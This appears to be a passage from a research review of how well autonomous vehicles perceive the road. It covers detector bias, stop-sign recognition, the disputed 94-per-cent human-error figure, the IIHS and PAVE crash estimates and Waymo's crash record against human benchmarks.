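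*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four large sets of street images and found the biggest gap by age. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, probably partly because a child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. The paper's first version, from 2023, also reported a gap of 7.5 points between light and dark skin, but the later version no longer lists this among its main findings. The evidence is therefore stronger for a gap by age than for one by skin tone.

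These detectors use only camera images, and no developer is known to use them unchanged in a robotaxi. Lidar does not record colour, so adding it should reduce any difference in detection between skin tones. It helps less with children, because a smaller body also returns fewer lidar points. Developers could show whether their robotaxis detect children less reliably than adults by publishing detection rates for both groups at each distance.

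### A stop sign behind a person

Software became able to read text in street photographs at about the same time as it became able to classify signs. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) describes a system that read over 96 per cent of house numbers correctly on a public test set and over 90 per cent on a harder one. Netzer and colleagues, who released the public set in 2011, had reported human accuracy of 98 per cent on single digits, which are easier to read than whole numbers. The system helped to extract close to 100 million street numbers for Google's maps. A map-maker can leave out a number that the software cannot read, but a car approaching a junction has to act even if it cannot read the sign.

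The software also has to recognise a sign early enough for the car to respond. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared the distance at which software recognised a stop sign with the distance the car needed to stop (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They ran five widely used object detectors on the same camera images and averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present. The sign counted as recognised once the average reached 0.75. To pass, the software had to recognise the sign before the car came within its stopping distance, and the average could not fall below 0.75 after that.

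Most of the tests were simulated, covering more than 2,000 combinations of weather, lighting and obstructions. The car travelled at 30 mph (48 km/h) and needed about 26 metres to stop. In clear weather, the detectors recognised the sign in good time when it was in full view, but only at about 13.5 metres when a parked ambulance covered part of it. At night in heavy rain, the average confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car came closer, and then passed the threshold at about 12.5 metres.

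The researchers then drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden behind a person. They calculated that the car would need about 19 metres to stop from 25 mph. At that distance the five detectors' average confidence was still zero, and it reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. Because all five missed the sign at 19 metres, comparing their outputs would not have revealed the mistake.

The 19-metre figure is based on a reaction time of one second. With the half-second that Schoettle assumed for a computer, the car would need about 14 metres and would still stop roughly a metre too late. This is often harmless at a stop line, but it could put the front of the car onto a pedestrian crossing.

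At 10 mph the detectors recognised the sign at about 28 metres, far beyond the 6 metres the car needed. But at about 10 metres their average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and it recovered only at about 7 metres. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a drop like this could make a car stop braking. Software that remembers objects from one moment to the next could avoid the problem, because a stop sign is still there when somebody blocks the view of it.

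The result is weak evidence of how often a robotaxi would miss such a sign. The researchers made one run at each speed, with a human driving, so they could not separate the effect of speed from that of exactly where the person stood. The car carried lidar and radar, but the researchers used only its camera. The detectors were off-the-shelf models trained on everyday photographs. A robotaxi usually also has a map that marks permanent stop signs, which would help at an ordinary junction but not with a temporary sign at roadworks. The researchers did not test human drivers, who can usually recognise a stop sign at a junction from part of the red octagon.

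### Measuring distance from a licence plate

Text can help a car even when its meaning is irrelevant. A single camera has trouble judging distance, but the problem disappears if the object's true size is known. Reddy and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography*, use the characters on American licence plates, whose height each state fixes. The distance is

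D = f·H/h

where H is the true height of the characters, h is their height in the image in pixels, and f is the focal length of the camera, also in pixels. On a Michigan plate the characters are 72 millimetres tall. With a focal length of 1,763 pixels, characters that measure 12.7 pixels in the image are 10 metres away.

The software first finds the plate and identifies the issuing state from its name or slogan if legible, and otherwise from the plate's colours. Character height varies by state, from 63 millimetres in Texas and Tennessee to 72 in Michigan. The software then averages the heights of at least three characters to reduce the effect of an error in measuring any one of them. A second program estimates depth from the whole image and takes over briefly when something hides the plate. A filter smooths the results over time and calculates how fast the gap is closing.

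In tests with parked vehicles, the average distance error was 23 centimetres at 10 metres (2.3 per cent) and 55 centimetres at 20 metres (2.8 per cent). Two general models that estimate distance from a single image, ZoeDepth and Depth Anything, had errors of 14 and 19 per cent at 10 metres. Reddy and Liu describe that comparison as preliminary, and they did not tune either model to their camera.

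The method's main weakness is its short range. At 100 metres the same characters would be just over one pixel tall at the resolution used for most of the tests, far too small to measure. Reddy and Liu tested accuracy only up to about 25 metres. Their live display ran at about one frame per second with the second program switched on, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 14 metres between frames. The method also needs a clean, visible plate, so it cannot measure the distance to a pedestrian, a fallen load or many oncoming cars in the 19 states that do not require front plates. It could help cheap driver-assistance systems keep their distance in slow traffic, but a vehicle with lidar already measures that distance directly, and much further ahead.

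### Whether a sign applies

If a roadside poster shows a life-size stop sign, a car's software may recognise the sign correctly and still make the mistake of braking for it. To avoid this, the software has to work out that the sign is part of a larger board, that it faces no junction and that no stop line lies in front of it. A map helps, but the software cannot ignore every sign missing from the map, because drivers have to obey a real stop sign held up by a road worker.

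Other signs apply only to some vehicles or at some times. Drivers who stay on the highway may see a 30 mph sign that applies only to the exit ramp. A school-zone limit may apply only while lights are flashing. A school bus's stop arm, a sign that closes a ramp and a police officer's hand signal can each override what the traffic lights and the map indicate. People sometimes put up misleading text on purpose, so a vehicle should not follow written instructions merely because it can read them.

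Sign benchmarks from 2011 onwards that compare software with people on cropped images cannot measure the ability to connect a sign to the right stretch of road and the right vehicles, because cropping removes the junction, the lane and the road worker. A longer range or a sharper camera gives the software more time to process these surroundings, but it still has to make the connection.

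## How many crashes better perception could prevent

Better perception can prevent a crash only if the driver would otherwise have failed to see or recognise something in time. To estimate how common such crashes are, researchers have used investigators' files to classify each driver's errors. The best-known figure from this kind of work is that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. The review *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* notes that several papers cite this figure as a sign of what automated vehicles could achieve.

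### Where the 94 per cent comes from

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) is a two-page summary of a survey carried out between 2005 and 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, representing about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded a single "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain of events. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent. NHTSA warned that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

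*Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) gives an example of how a single critical reason can leave out other factors in a crash. A car going downhill round a bend in the rain, near the 40 mph speed limit, aquaplaned, crossed the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. The rear tyres had no tread left, so the investigators gave the tyres as the critical reason, which puts the crash among the 2 per cent assigned to vehicles. They also noted that the driver was going too fast for the conditions and that there was standing water on the road. New tyres, a lower speed or better drainage might each have prevented the crash.

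The same applies to crashes assigned to drivers. In Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020), Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network, which campaigns for safer streets, argues that the 94% figure keeps communities from adopting effective policies and street designs.

The 94 per cent also covers every kind of driver error. Of the critical reasons assigned to drivers, 41 per cent were recognition errors, such as distraction or not looking properly, 33 per cent were decision errors, such as driving too fast for a bend, and 11 per cent were performance errors, such as overcorrecting. The rest included falling asleep. Recognition errors were the critical reason in about 39 per cent of all crashes.

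Replacing the human driver with a computer does not eliminate error, because the computer can make the same mistakes or new ones. The journal article *Multiple vehicle cooperation and collision avoidance in automated vehicles* does not account for this when it states that automated systems prevent 94 per cent of driver-error accidents.

### The Insurance Institute's estimate

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, made a more careful estimate from the same survey. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. Instead of relying on one critical reason, they reviewed the files of more than 5,000 crashes and sorted every driver error that contributed into five classes:

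| Class of error | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, recognising a hazard too late | 23% (no other class involved) |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another driver will do | 17% |

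They then imagined that every vehicle on the road was automated, perceived everything and was never incapacitated, but otherwise made the same errors as people. That would prevent 33 per cent of crashes, and 67 per cent could remain. The last three rows of the table describe the remaining crashes. They add up to 81 per cent rather than 67 because many crashes involved more than one class of error.

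The figures in the table are from the final journal article. Some published figures differ slightly because they come from the May 2020 preprint, which gave 24 per cent for perception alone, 34 per cent for the preventable total and 39 per cent for planning. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Says Autonomous Vehicles Have Crashes Too* (2020) reprints the preprint's abstract.

The 23 per cent excludes crashes in which the driver also made a planning error. Suppose a speeding driver looks down at a phone and hits a car that has braked ahead. Mueller and colleagues would count this crash among those that could remain, because speeding is a planning error. Yet a computer that was watching the road might have stopped in time even at the same speed. Such cases seem to be common, since NHTSA found that a recognition error was the last failure in about 39 per cent of crashes. The two classifications do not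 match exactly, but the 23 per cent probably leaves out many crashes that better perception would prevent.

The sample may lower the estimate further. It covers only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, which leaves out the hours when darkness, alcohol and fatigue are most likely to contribute to crashes. It also predates the widespread use of smartphones.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) acknowledges that preventing the full third would require sensors that worked perfectly and systems that never malfunctioned. The perception class also includes crashes where something blocked the driver's view, and cameras and lidar cannot see through obstructions either. An automated vehicle sharing the road with human drivers may also be unable to avoid being hit from behind by a distracted driver. The share of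 crashes that better perception could prevent may therefore be higher or lower than a third.

### The industry's reply

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, non-profit groups and universities, replied on the day the institute announced its results. PAVE (2020) objected that automated vehicles have advantages besides better perception and freedom from incapacitation, since developers can also program them never to speed or break traffic laws. The study had found speeding in 23 per cent of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15 per cent, so PAVE added 38 points to the preliminary 34 per cent to get 72 per cent. PAVE also described the 34 per cent as a share of road deaths, although the study counted crashes, most of which are not fatal.

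The 72 per cent figure combines two ways of counting. Mueller and colleagues counted a perception error as preventable only when no other class of error was involved, whereas PAVE counted speeding and illegal manoeuvres whenever they contributed. PAVE also added the speeding and illegal-manoeuvre crashes together as though no crash involved both.

The published percentages allow a rough check of PAVE's figure. Suppose that automated vehicles made no planning errors but made the same prediction and execution errors as human drivers. Those errors contributed to 17 and 23 per cent of crashes respectively, so up to 40 per cent of crashes could remain, plus the few that vehicle failures cause. At least 26 per cent would remain, which is the 67 per cent minus the 41 per cent that involved planning errors. The preventable share would then be between slightly under 60 and 74 per cent, with PAVE's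 figure near the top of that range.

According to Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent*, PAVE also expects automated vehicles to have a large advantage in execution, which would further raise the share of crashes prevented.

Both sides accept that automated vehicles will perceive better than people and never drive drunk. They disagree about whether the vehicles will repeat human choices about speed and risk. The institute worried that riders in a hurry would want to go faster and that developers might let them. It also pointed to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after failing to predict that she would cross. PAVE replied that the Uber crash was an outlier and that no developer had hinted at letting riders put speed before safety. It compared the institute's conclusion to saying that a marble won't roll far if it isn't round.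 Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* similarly said that developers are already trying to build vehicles that drive more safely than people.

The institute's estimate was conditional, but many headlines left out the condition. Jessica Cicchino, a co-author, said in Claims Journal's *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes* (2020) that the estimate was meant to show what would happen "if you don't deal with those issues".

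Obeying the law would not prevent all of these crashes. The Camry was travelling near the speed limit, so a program that kept to the limit would have driven it into the water at about the same speed. The institute wants automated vehicles to drive more slowly than a human would in poor visibility or where there are many pedestrians. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later study from the same institute, found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers, which suggests that at least one developer has done more than improve perception.

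### What the sensors could have detected

In a study reported in *Autonomous Vehicles and Safety of Vulnerable Road Users* (Shay, Khattak and Wali, 2019), Tabitha Combs and colleagues examined the assumption of perfect sensors using 4,773 pedestrian deaths on American roads in 2015. They judged 130 to be physically unavoidable and checked the conditions of the rest against each sensor's weaknesses. About 76 per cent happened in darkness or low light, which they considered beyond a camera's ability. Fog, rain or snow was present in 10 per cent, and they treated these conditions as a problem for both cameras and lidar. In 6 per cent the pedestrian was standing still, which they considered a problem for radar.

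On these assumptions, cameras alone could have detected the pedestrian in at most about a quarter of the deaths. That probably underestimates cameras, because headlights give them some range at night and they have improved since. Combinations of sensors did much better. The review *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* cites a range from under 30 to over 90 per cent of fatalities, depending on the sensors. Even the higher figure is an upper limit on detection, not an estimate of lives saved, because Combs and colleagues assumed that the software would interpret every signal correctly and that the vehicle could always avoid the pedestrian.

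Herbers, Doerzaph and Stowe (2024), in *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology*, studied situations where sensors are weakest. From recordings of volunteers' everyday driving, they reconstructed 68 crashes and near-crashes in which something, usually another vehicle, had blocked the driver's view. They calculated how hard the car would have needed to brake if it had reacted as soon as its sensors had a clear line to the other vehicle. Braking at less than 1 g would have been enough in 75 per cent of the events. If the two vehicles had exchanged their positions and speeds by radio, the car would have had an average of half a second more warning, and the share would have risen to 91 per cent.

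These figures are optimistic because they assume faultless detection and braking at 1 g, which is harder than the 0.8 g or so that tyres typically manage on dry asphalt. They also do not show that sensors would have done better than the drivers in the recordings. Only three of the 68 events ended in a collision, because most of the drivers braked and swerved, whereas the calculation allowed only braking.

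### Whether the gains level off

Galloway (2023) compared a real perception system with a perfect one in a Virginia Tech master's thesis, *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes*. Galloway first identified common types of junction crash, including rear-end collisions, left turns across another car's path and crossing paths. On a closed track, a Lincoln converted for automated driving then stood still while another car drove each manoeuvre three times. Galloway compared the position that the Lincoln's software reported with the other car's precise satellite position. Along the worse of two axes, the median error was about half a metre in the rear-end case and 4.6 metres for crossing paths. In the crossing tests, most of the large errors occurred when the software failed to combine its camera and radar data.

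Galloway then simulated an automated car on course to hit another car in seven configurations. The automated car began to brake or steer at 90, 80 or 70 per cent of the distance it needed to stop, so braking alone could never prevent the collision. For each configuration and distance, Galloway ran 50 combinations of braking and steering, once with perfect perception and once with the errors measured on the track, for a total of 2,100 simulations.

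The measured errors did not greatly change how often the cars collided or their speed on impact. The average risk of serious injury to the automated car's driver differed from that with perfect perception by 0 to 6.2 percentage points, mainly because the position errors changed the angle of impact. The risk was usually higher with the measured errors, but sometimes it was higher with perfect perception. Starting to brake or steer later had a clearer effect and generally led to more collisions at higher speeds.

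This is weak evidence that better detection would prevent few crashes. Both versions of the car began to react at the same moment, so better detection could not provide its main benefit, an earlier response. As Galloway acknowledged, a real car that overestimates the distance to a hazard may brake too late. The simulations also compared only two levels of perception, so they cannot show whether gains level off as perception improves.

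*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that, in a simulated encounter with cross traffic, delaying the perception data by 40 simulation cycles tripled the odds of an accident. A delay of 20 cycles had no significant effect on those odds, but it brought the cars almost a metre closer together. In that situation, cutting the delay from 40 cycles to 20 would prevent accidents, while cutting it further might only add some room between the cars.

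In the same experiment, the effect of a perception error depended on which vehicle it concerned. When the software missed one of the first two cars on the cross street, or perceived one falsely, the odds of an accident rose five- or sixfold. The same errors with the third car reduced the odds to about a quarter of the baseline, probably because of how the cars were timed in the simulation.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that a given rate of perception failures did more harm on open road than at junctions when speeds were high, but more harm at junctions when speeds were low. It recommends that developers first improve perception for fast, open roads.

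The usual scores for detection software don't reflect these differences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a system's score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. A developer could therefore raise its score by detecting more of the distant parked cars, yet prevent hardly any collisions. The paper proposes scoring each missed object by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid it, and each false alarm by how much speed the vehicle would lose unnecessarily.

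*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) estimates the benefit of vehicles sharing what their sensors detect, using a score that gives more weight to dangerous errors. Its example is a junction where human drivers have about 11 collisions a year. If automated vehicles cut that to 1.44, then by the model's estimate, shared perception could in principle eliminate the rest. But the model assumes that each further improvement in perception prevents as many collisions as the last, with no diminishing returns. It also leaves out collisions in which the vehicle perceives everything and still chooses the wrong speed.

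## Waymo's crash record over 270 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo publishes their crash record on a data page, which covers 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. No other company publishes data on enough miles for a comparison on this scale.

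Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Kind of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
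| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

For the first three rows, Waymo reports the percentage and the difference, such as 841 fewer injury crashes, and the counts are calculated from those two figures. The ranges in the last column were calculated for this report. They show how much Waymo's counts could have varied by chance, assuming the benchmark is exact.

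The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the count could rise. If it doubled to six, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

The percentages have changed little as the mileage has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, 83 per cent fewer than the 78 expected. Waymo (2026) reported a reduction of 82 per cent in both airbag and injury crashes over 220 million miles. It quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan as saying that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

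### Building the human benchmark

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used this method for the first 56.7 million miles. Its authors include Waymo researchers, but the study passed peer review.

Waymo's crash data come from reports that NHTSA has required operators of automated vehicles to file since 2021. These include contacts that few human drivers would report. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The total number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety, so the comparison focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. According to Waymo's release notes, NHTSA stopped requiring reports in June 2025 for crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no injury, unless the automated vehicle struck something or no other vehicle was involved. No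 human crash data follow the same rule, so Waymo dropped its comparison covering crashes of all severities.

The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of distance driven for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

The benchmark counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with another car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver. If the benchmark counted crashes, the robotaxi's crash rate would look twice as high as theirs.

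NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those two comparisons than they should.

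The last adjustment is for location. Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, where Waymo does much of its driving, so Waymo divides each area into map cells and gives more weight to the cells where its cars drive most.

This adjustment matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues, whose IIHS study covered 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, built their own benchmark without weighting by location. The table gives human drivers' injury crashes per million miles in both, after removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes:

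| | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Los Angeles | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Austin | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| San Francisco | 4.6 | 1.3 |

The two benchmarks agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's figure is about three and a half times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its robotaxis work. Waymo's choice is better in principle, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes, so the overall result depends heavily on the benchmark used there.

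If Teoh and colleagues' San Francisco rate replaced Waymo's, Waymo's robotaxis would have had about 71 per cent fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes would lower the reduction to about 57 per cent, but this comparison is biased against Waymo because its crash reports are nearly complete and those of human drivers are not.

Teoh and colleagues avoided the problem of unreported crashes in another way, by reading the account of each crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes in the 50 million miles and based their 68 per cent reduction (range 60 to 75 per cent) on that count. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35 per cent, though for injury crashes alone it was about 76 per cent. One possible reason for the difference, according to Waymo's release notes, is that California's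 police records leave out many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

### Objections to the comparison

Weighting by location does not make Waymo's driving identical to human driving. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human ones. Waymo may do much more of its driving on slow streets, where collisions tend to be less severe, or it may crash less on fast ones. A map cell can contain both a fast avenue and the side street next to it, so Waymo's weighting cannot show which explanation is right.

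Time of day may bias the comparison in the other direction. Waymo says crash rates are generally higher late at night, but it cannot adjust for this because the human mileage figures are annual averages. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars, the benchmark understates how often human drivers would crash over the same mix of hours. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record does not cover driving in snow.

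A larger gap is that both comparisons leave out freeways and interstates, where long sensing range should prevent the most collisions. These roads accounted for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo says that its freeway mileage is still too small to compare and that it will report these roads separately later.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about six over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. If Waymo had been in three fatal crashes, chance could easily explain the difference. Waymo therefore counts deaths together with serious injuries and does not report deaths separately.

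Waymo also points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent. The second result is better evidence of how well the software perceives and responds to danger, because it can avoid starting many crashes simply by not driving drunk or speeding. But these are the company's own simulations, so they are weaker evidence than the crashes on the road.

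Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which reduces the number of people a crash can injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty robotaxi. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all operators of driverless cars. Among crashes serious enough to report, somebody was injured in 14 per cent of those with an empty automated vehicle and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers.

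If Waymo's empty cars had been as likely to be in an injury crash as the occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would have been about 72 per cent. This correction is rough, because trips with passengers may differ in route, time and speed. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the car, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82 per cent. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the result.

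Another objection is that human drivers set too low a standard. Streetsblog USA makes this objection in the headline of *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below it does not by itself make a vehicle safe. Waymo answers that the average driver is the right comparison because it wants to measure the effect of its cars on today's roads.

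An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Professional drivers might be a fairer benchmark for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated vehicles in San Francisco with Uber and other ride-hail drivers, but it covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo says that no public data cover such drivers across enough places and kinds of crash.

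A crash record also leaves out dangerous mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

### What the record says about sensing

Waymo's crash record reflects the whole system, not only the sensors. Its robotaxis have lidar and radar, but they also never drink, get tired or look at a phone, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers on a limited scale, and described those drivers as people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". His comment does not mention how far or how well the sensors detect objects.

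Breaking the injury crashes down by type gives some clues about what the sensors contribute. Besides the crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the main groups are:

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
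| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |

Single-vehicle crashes are the weakest evidence about sensing. A driver who leaves the road and hits a tree may have been drunk, asleep or going too fast, and could have avoided the tree without seeing farther than people normally do.

Junction crashes are more informative. They account for almost half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo avoided, and Kusano and colleagues had already found their largest reduction at junctions. Each collision between two vehicles counts once for each driver, even if only one of them made a mistake. Robotaxis that made no mistakes but did nothing to avoid other people's would therefore cut their junction crashes roughly in half, to about 200. Waymo's had 15, so they probably also avoid most of the crashes that other drivers would cause, for example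 by running a red light.

To avoid a car that fails to stop, the robotaxi has to detect it, predict that it will not stop, and brake in time. Constant attention and sensors that cover every direction help. Long sensing range probably matters less, since it gave the computer no extra time in Schoettle's example of two cars approaching a junction. Lower speeds and easier routes may also explain part of the reduction in crashes.

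Jang found a related pattern across all operators by comparing the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. The study compared 828 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes, at 23 to 46 per cent of their share of the human crashes. Making that turn safely requires judging the distance and speed of an oncoming car, which lidar and radar measure directly. But operators can also choose routes with fewer difficult turns, and in some of these crashes the other driver turns.

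Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the companies' written accounts. The model agreed with the federal data in 74 per cent of the cases where Jang could check the crash type, but Jang could not use those data to check whether it had identified turns across traffic correctly. Jang therefore also made a more cautious comparison, counting every crash with another vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. These crashes still made up a smaller share for automated vehicles than for human drivers in the main comparisons (57 to 76 per cent of the human share), but not after Jang adjusted the human sample to match the conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

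Pedestrian crashes at night would be the most direct test of the sensors, because their advantage over the eye is clearest in the dark. If sensing explains much of Waymo's record, its reduction in pedestrian crashes should be larger on dark streets than in daylight. However, drunk and tired drivers are also more common at night, so Waymo would have to be compared with sober, alert people driving at similar speeds on the same streets. Nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Waymo uses a model of an attentive human driver in simulations, but says it cannot derive a crash rate from the model.

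Existing data reveal little about Waymo's crash risk in the dark. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. They did not know how far each group drove in the dark, so they could not tell whether the difference reflected higher risk or more night driving. Their study also included only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to confirm Waymo's figures for these groups. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists could have been anywhere from about 60 per cent lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high.

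Waymo also combines all its hardware and software versions in one record. Separate figures for each generation would show whether cars with better sensors crash less, though the software usually changes at the same time. To isolate the effect of sensing, a simulation could replay recorded encounters with the same software, first with the full sensor data and then with only what a human driver could have seen. Any additional collisions in the second run would come from the loss of sensing alone.

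### When other drivers hit the robotaxi

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Many of them would be hard to prevent with better sensing. For example, a robotaxi that has stopped for a pedestrian may detect a van approaching too fast from behind, but it cannot move forward without endangering the pedestrian.

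Teoh and colleagues studied 64 Waymo crashes. The robotaxi was stationary before the impact in 28 of them and moving at 5 mph or less in another six. They judged that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle in 11 crashes and definitely or possibly the main contributor in 10. Improvements to Waymo's driving would therefore most obviously affect only a small share of the remaining crashes, although a robotaxi can sometimes avoid a collision that somebody else has caused.

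Airbag deployments show the same pattern. The robotaxi's own airbag deployed in only about 13 of the roughly 80 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. For human drivers, the share is about two-thirds. Front airbags respond to frontal impacts, so in a rear-end crash they are more likely to deploy in the car behind.

People have suspected that automated cars invite rear-end crashes since early tests in California. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, found that conventional cars rear-ended test vehicles about twice as often as they rear-ended one another. But test companies had to report every minor contact, which exaggerates the difference. An early review of 12 crashes, *Autonomous Vehicles*, concluded that the automated car was at fault in only one. It suggested that in most of the remaining crashes, the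 other driver had expected the automated car to behave differently. For example, a driver following a robotaxi might expect it to go through an amber light, and so fail to react when it stops.

In more recent data, Jang found that automated vehicles hit the car ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind (a ratio of 0.12, with a range of 0.05 to 0.23). For rear-end crashes between two human drivers, the ratio is one to one, because each crash has one driver who strikes and one whose car is struck.

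Jang based this ratio on the recorded position of the damage because the written accounts were unreliable about which vehicle struck the other. The damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but a language model identified only seven of these from the companies' written accounts. Teoh and colleagues relied on the written accounts, so they may also have missed some cases.

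A low ratio could mean that automated vehicles rarely hit others, or that others hit them unusually often. Rates per mile can distinguish between these explanations. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's robotaxis ran into the car ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the robotaxis 40 per cent less often than into human drivers' cars, but the 40 per cent figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its uncertainty range is from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often.

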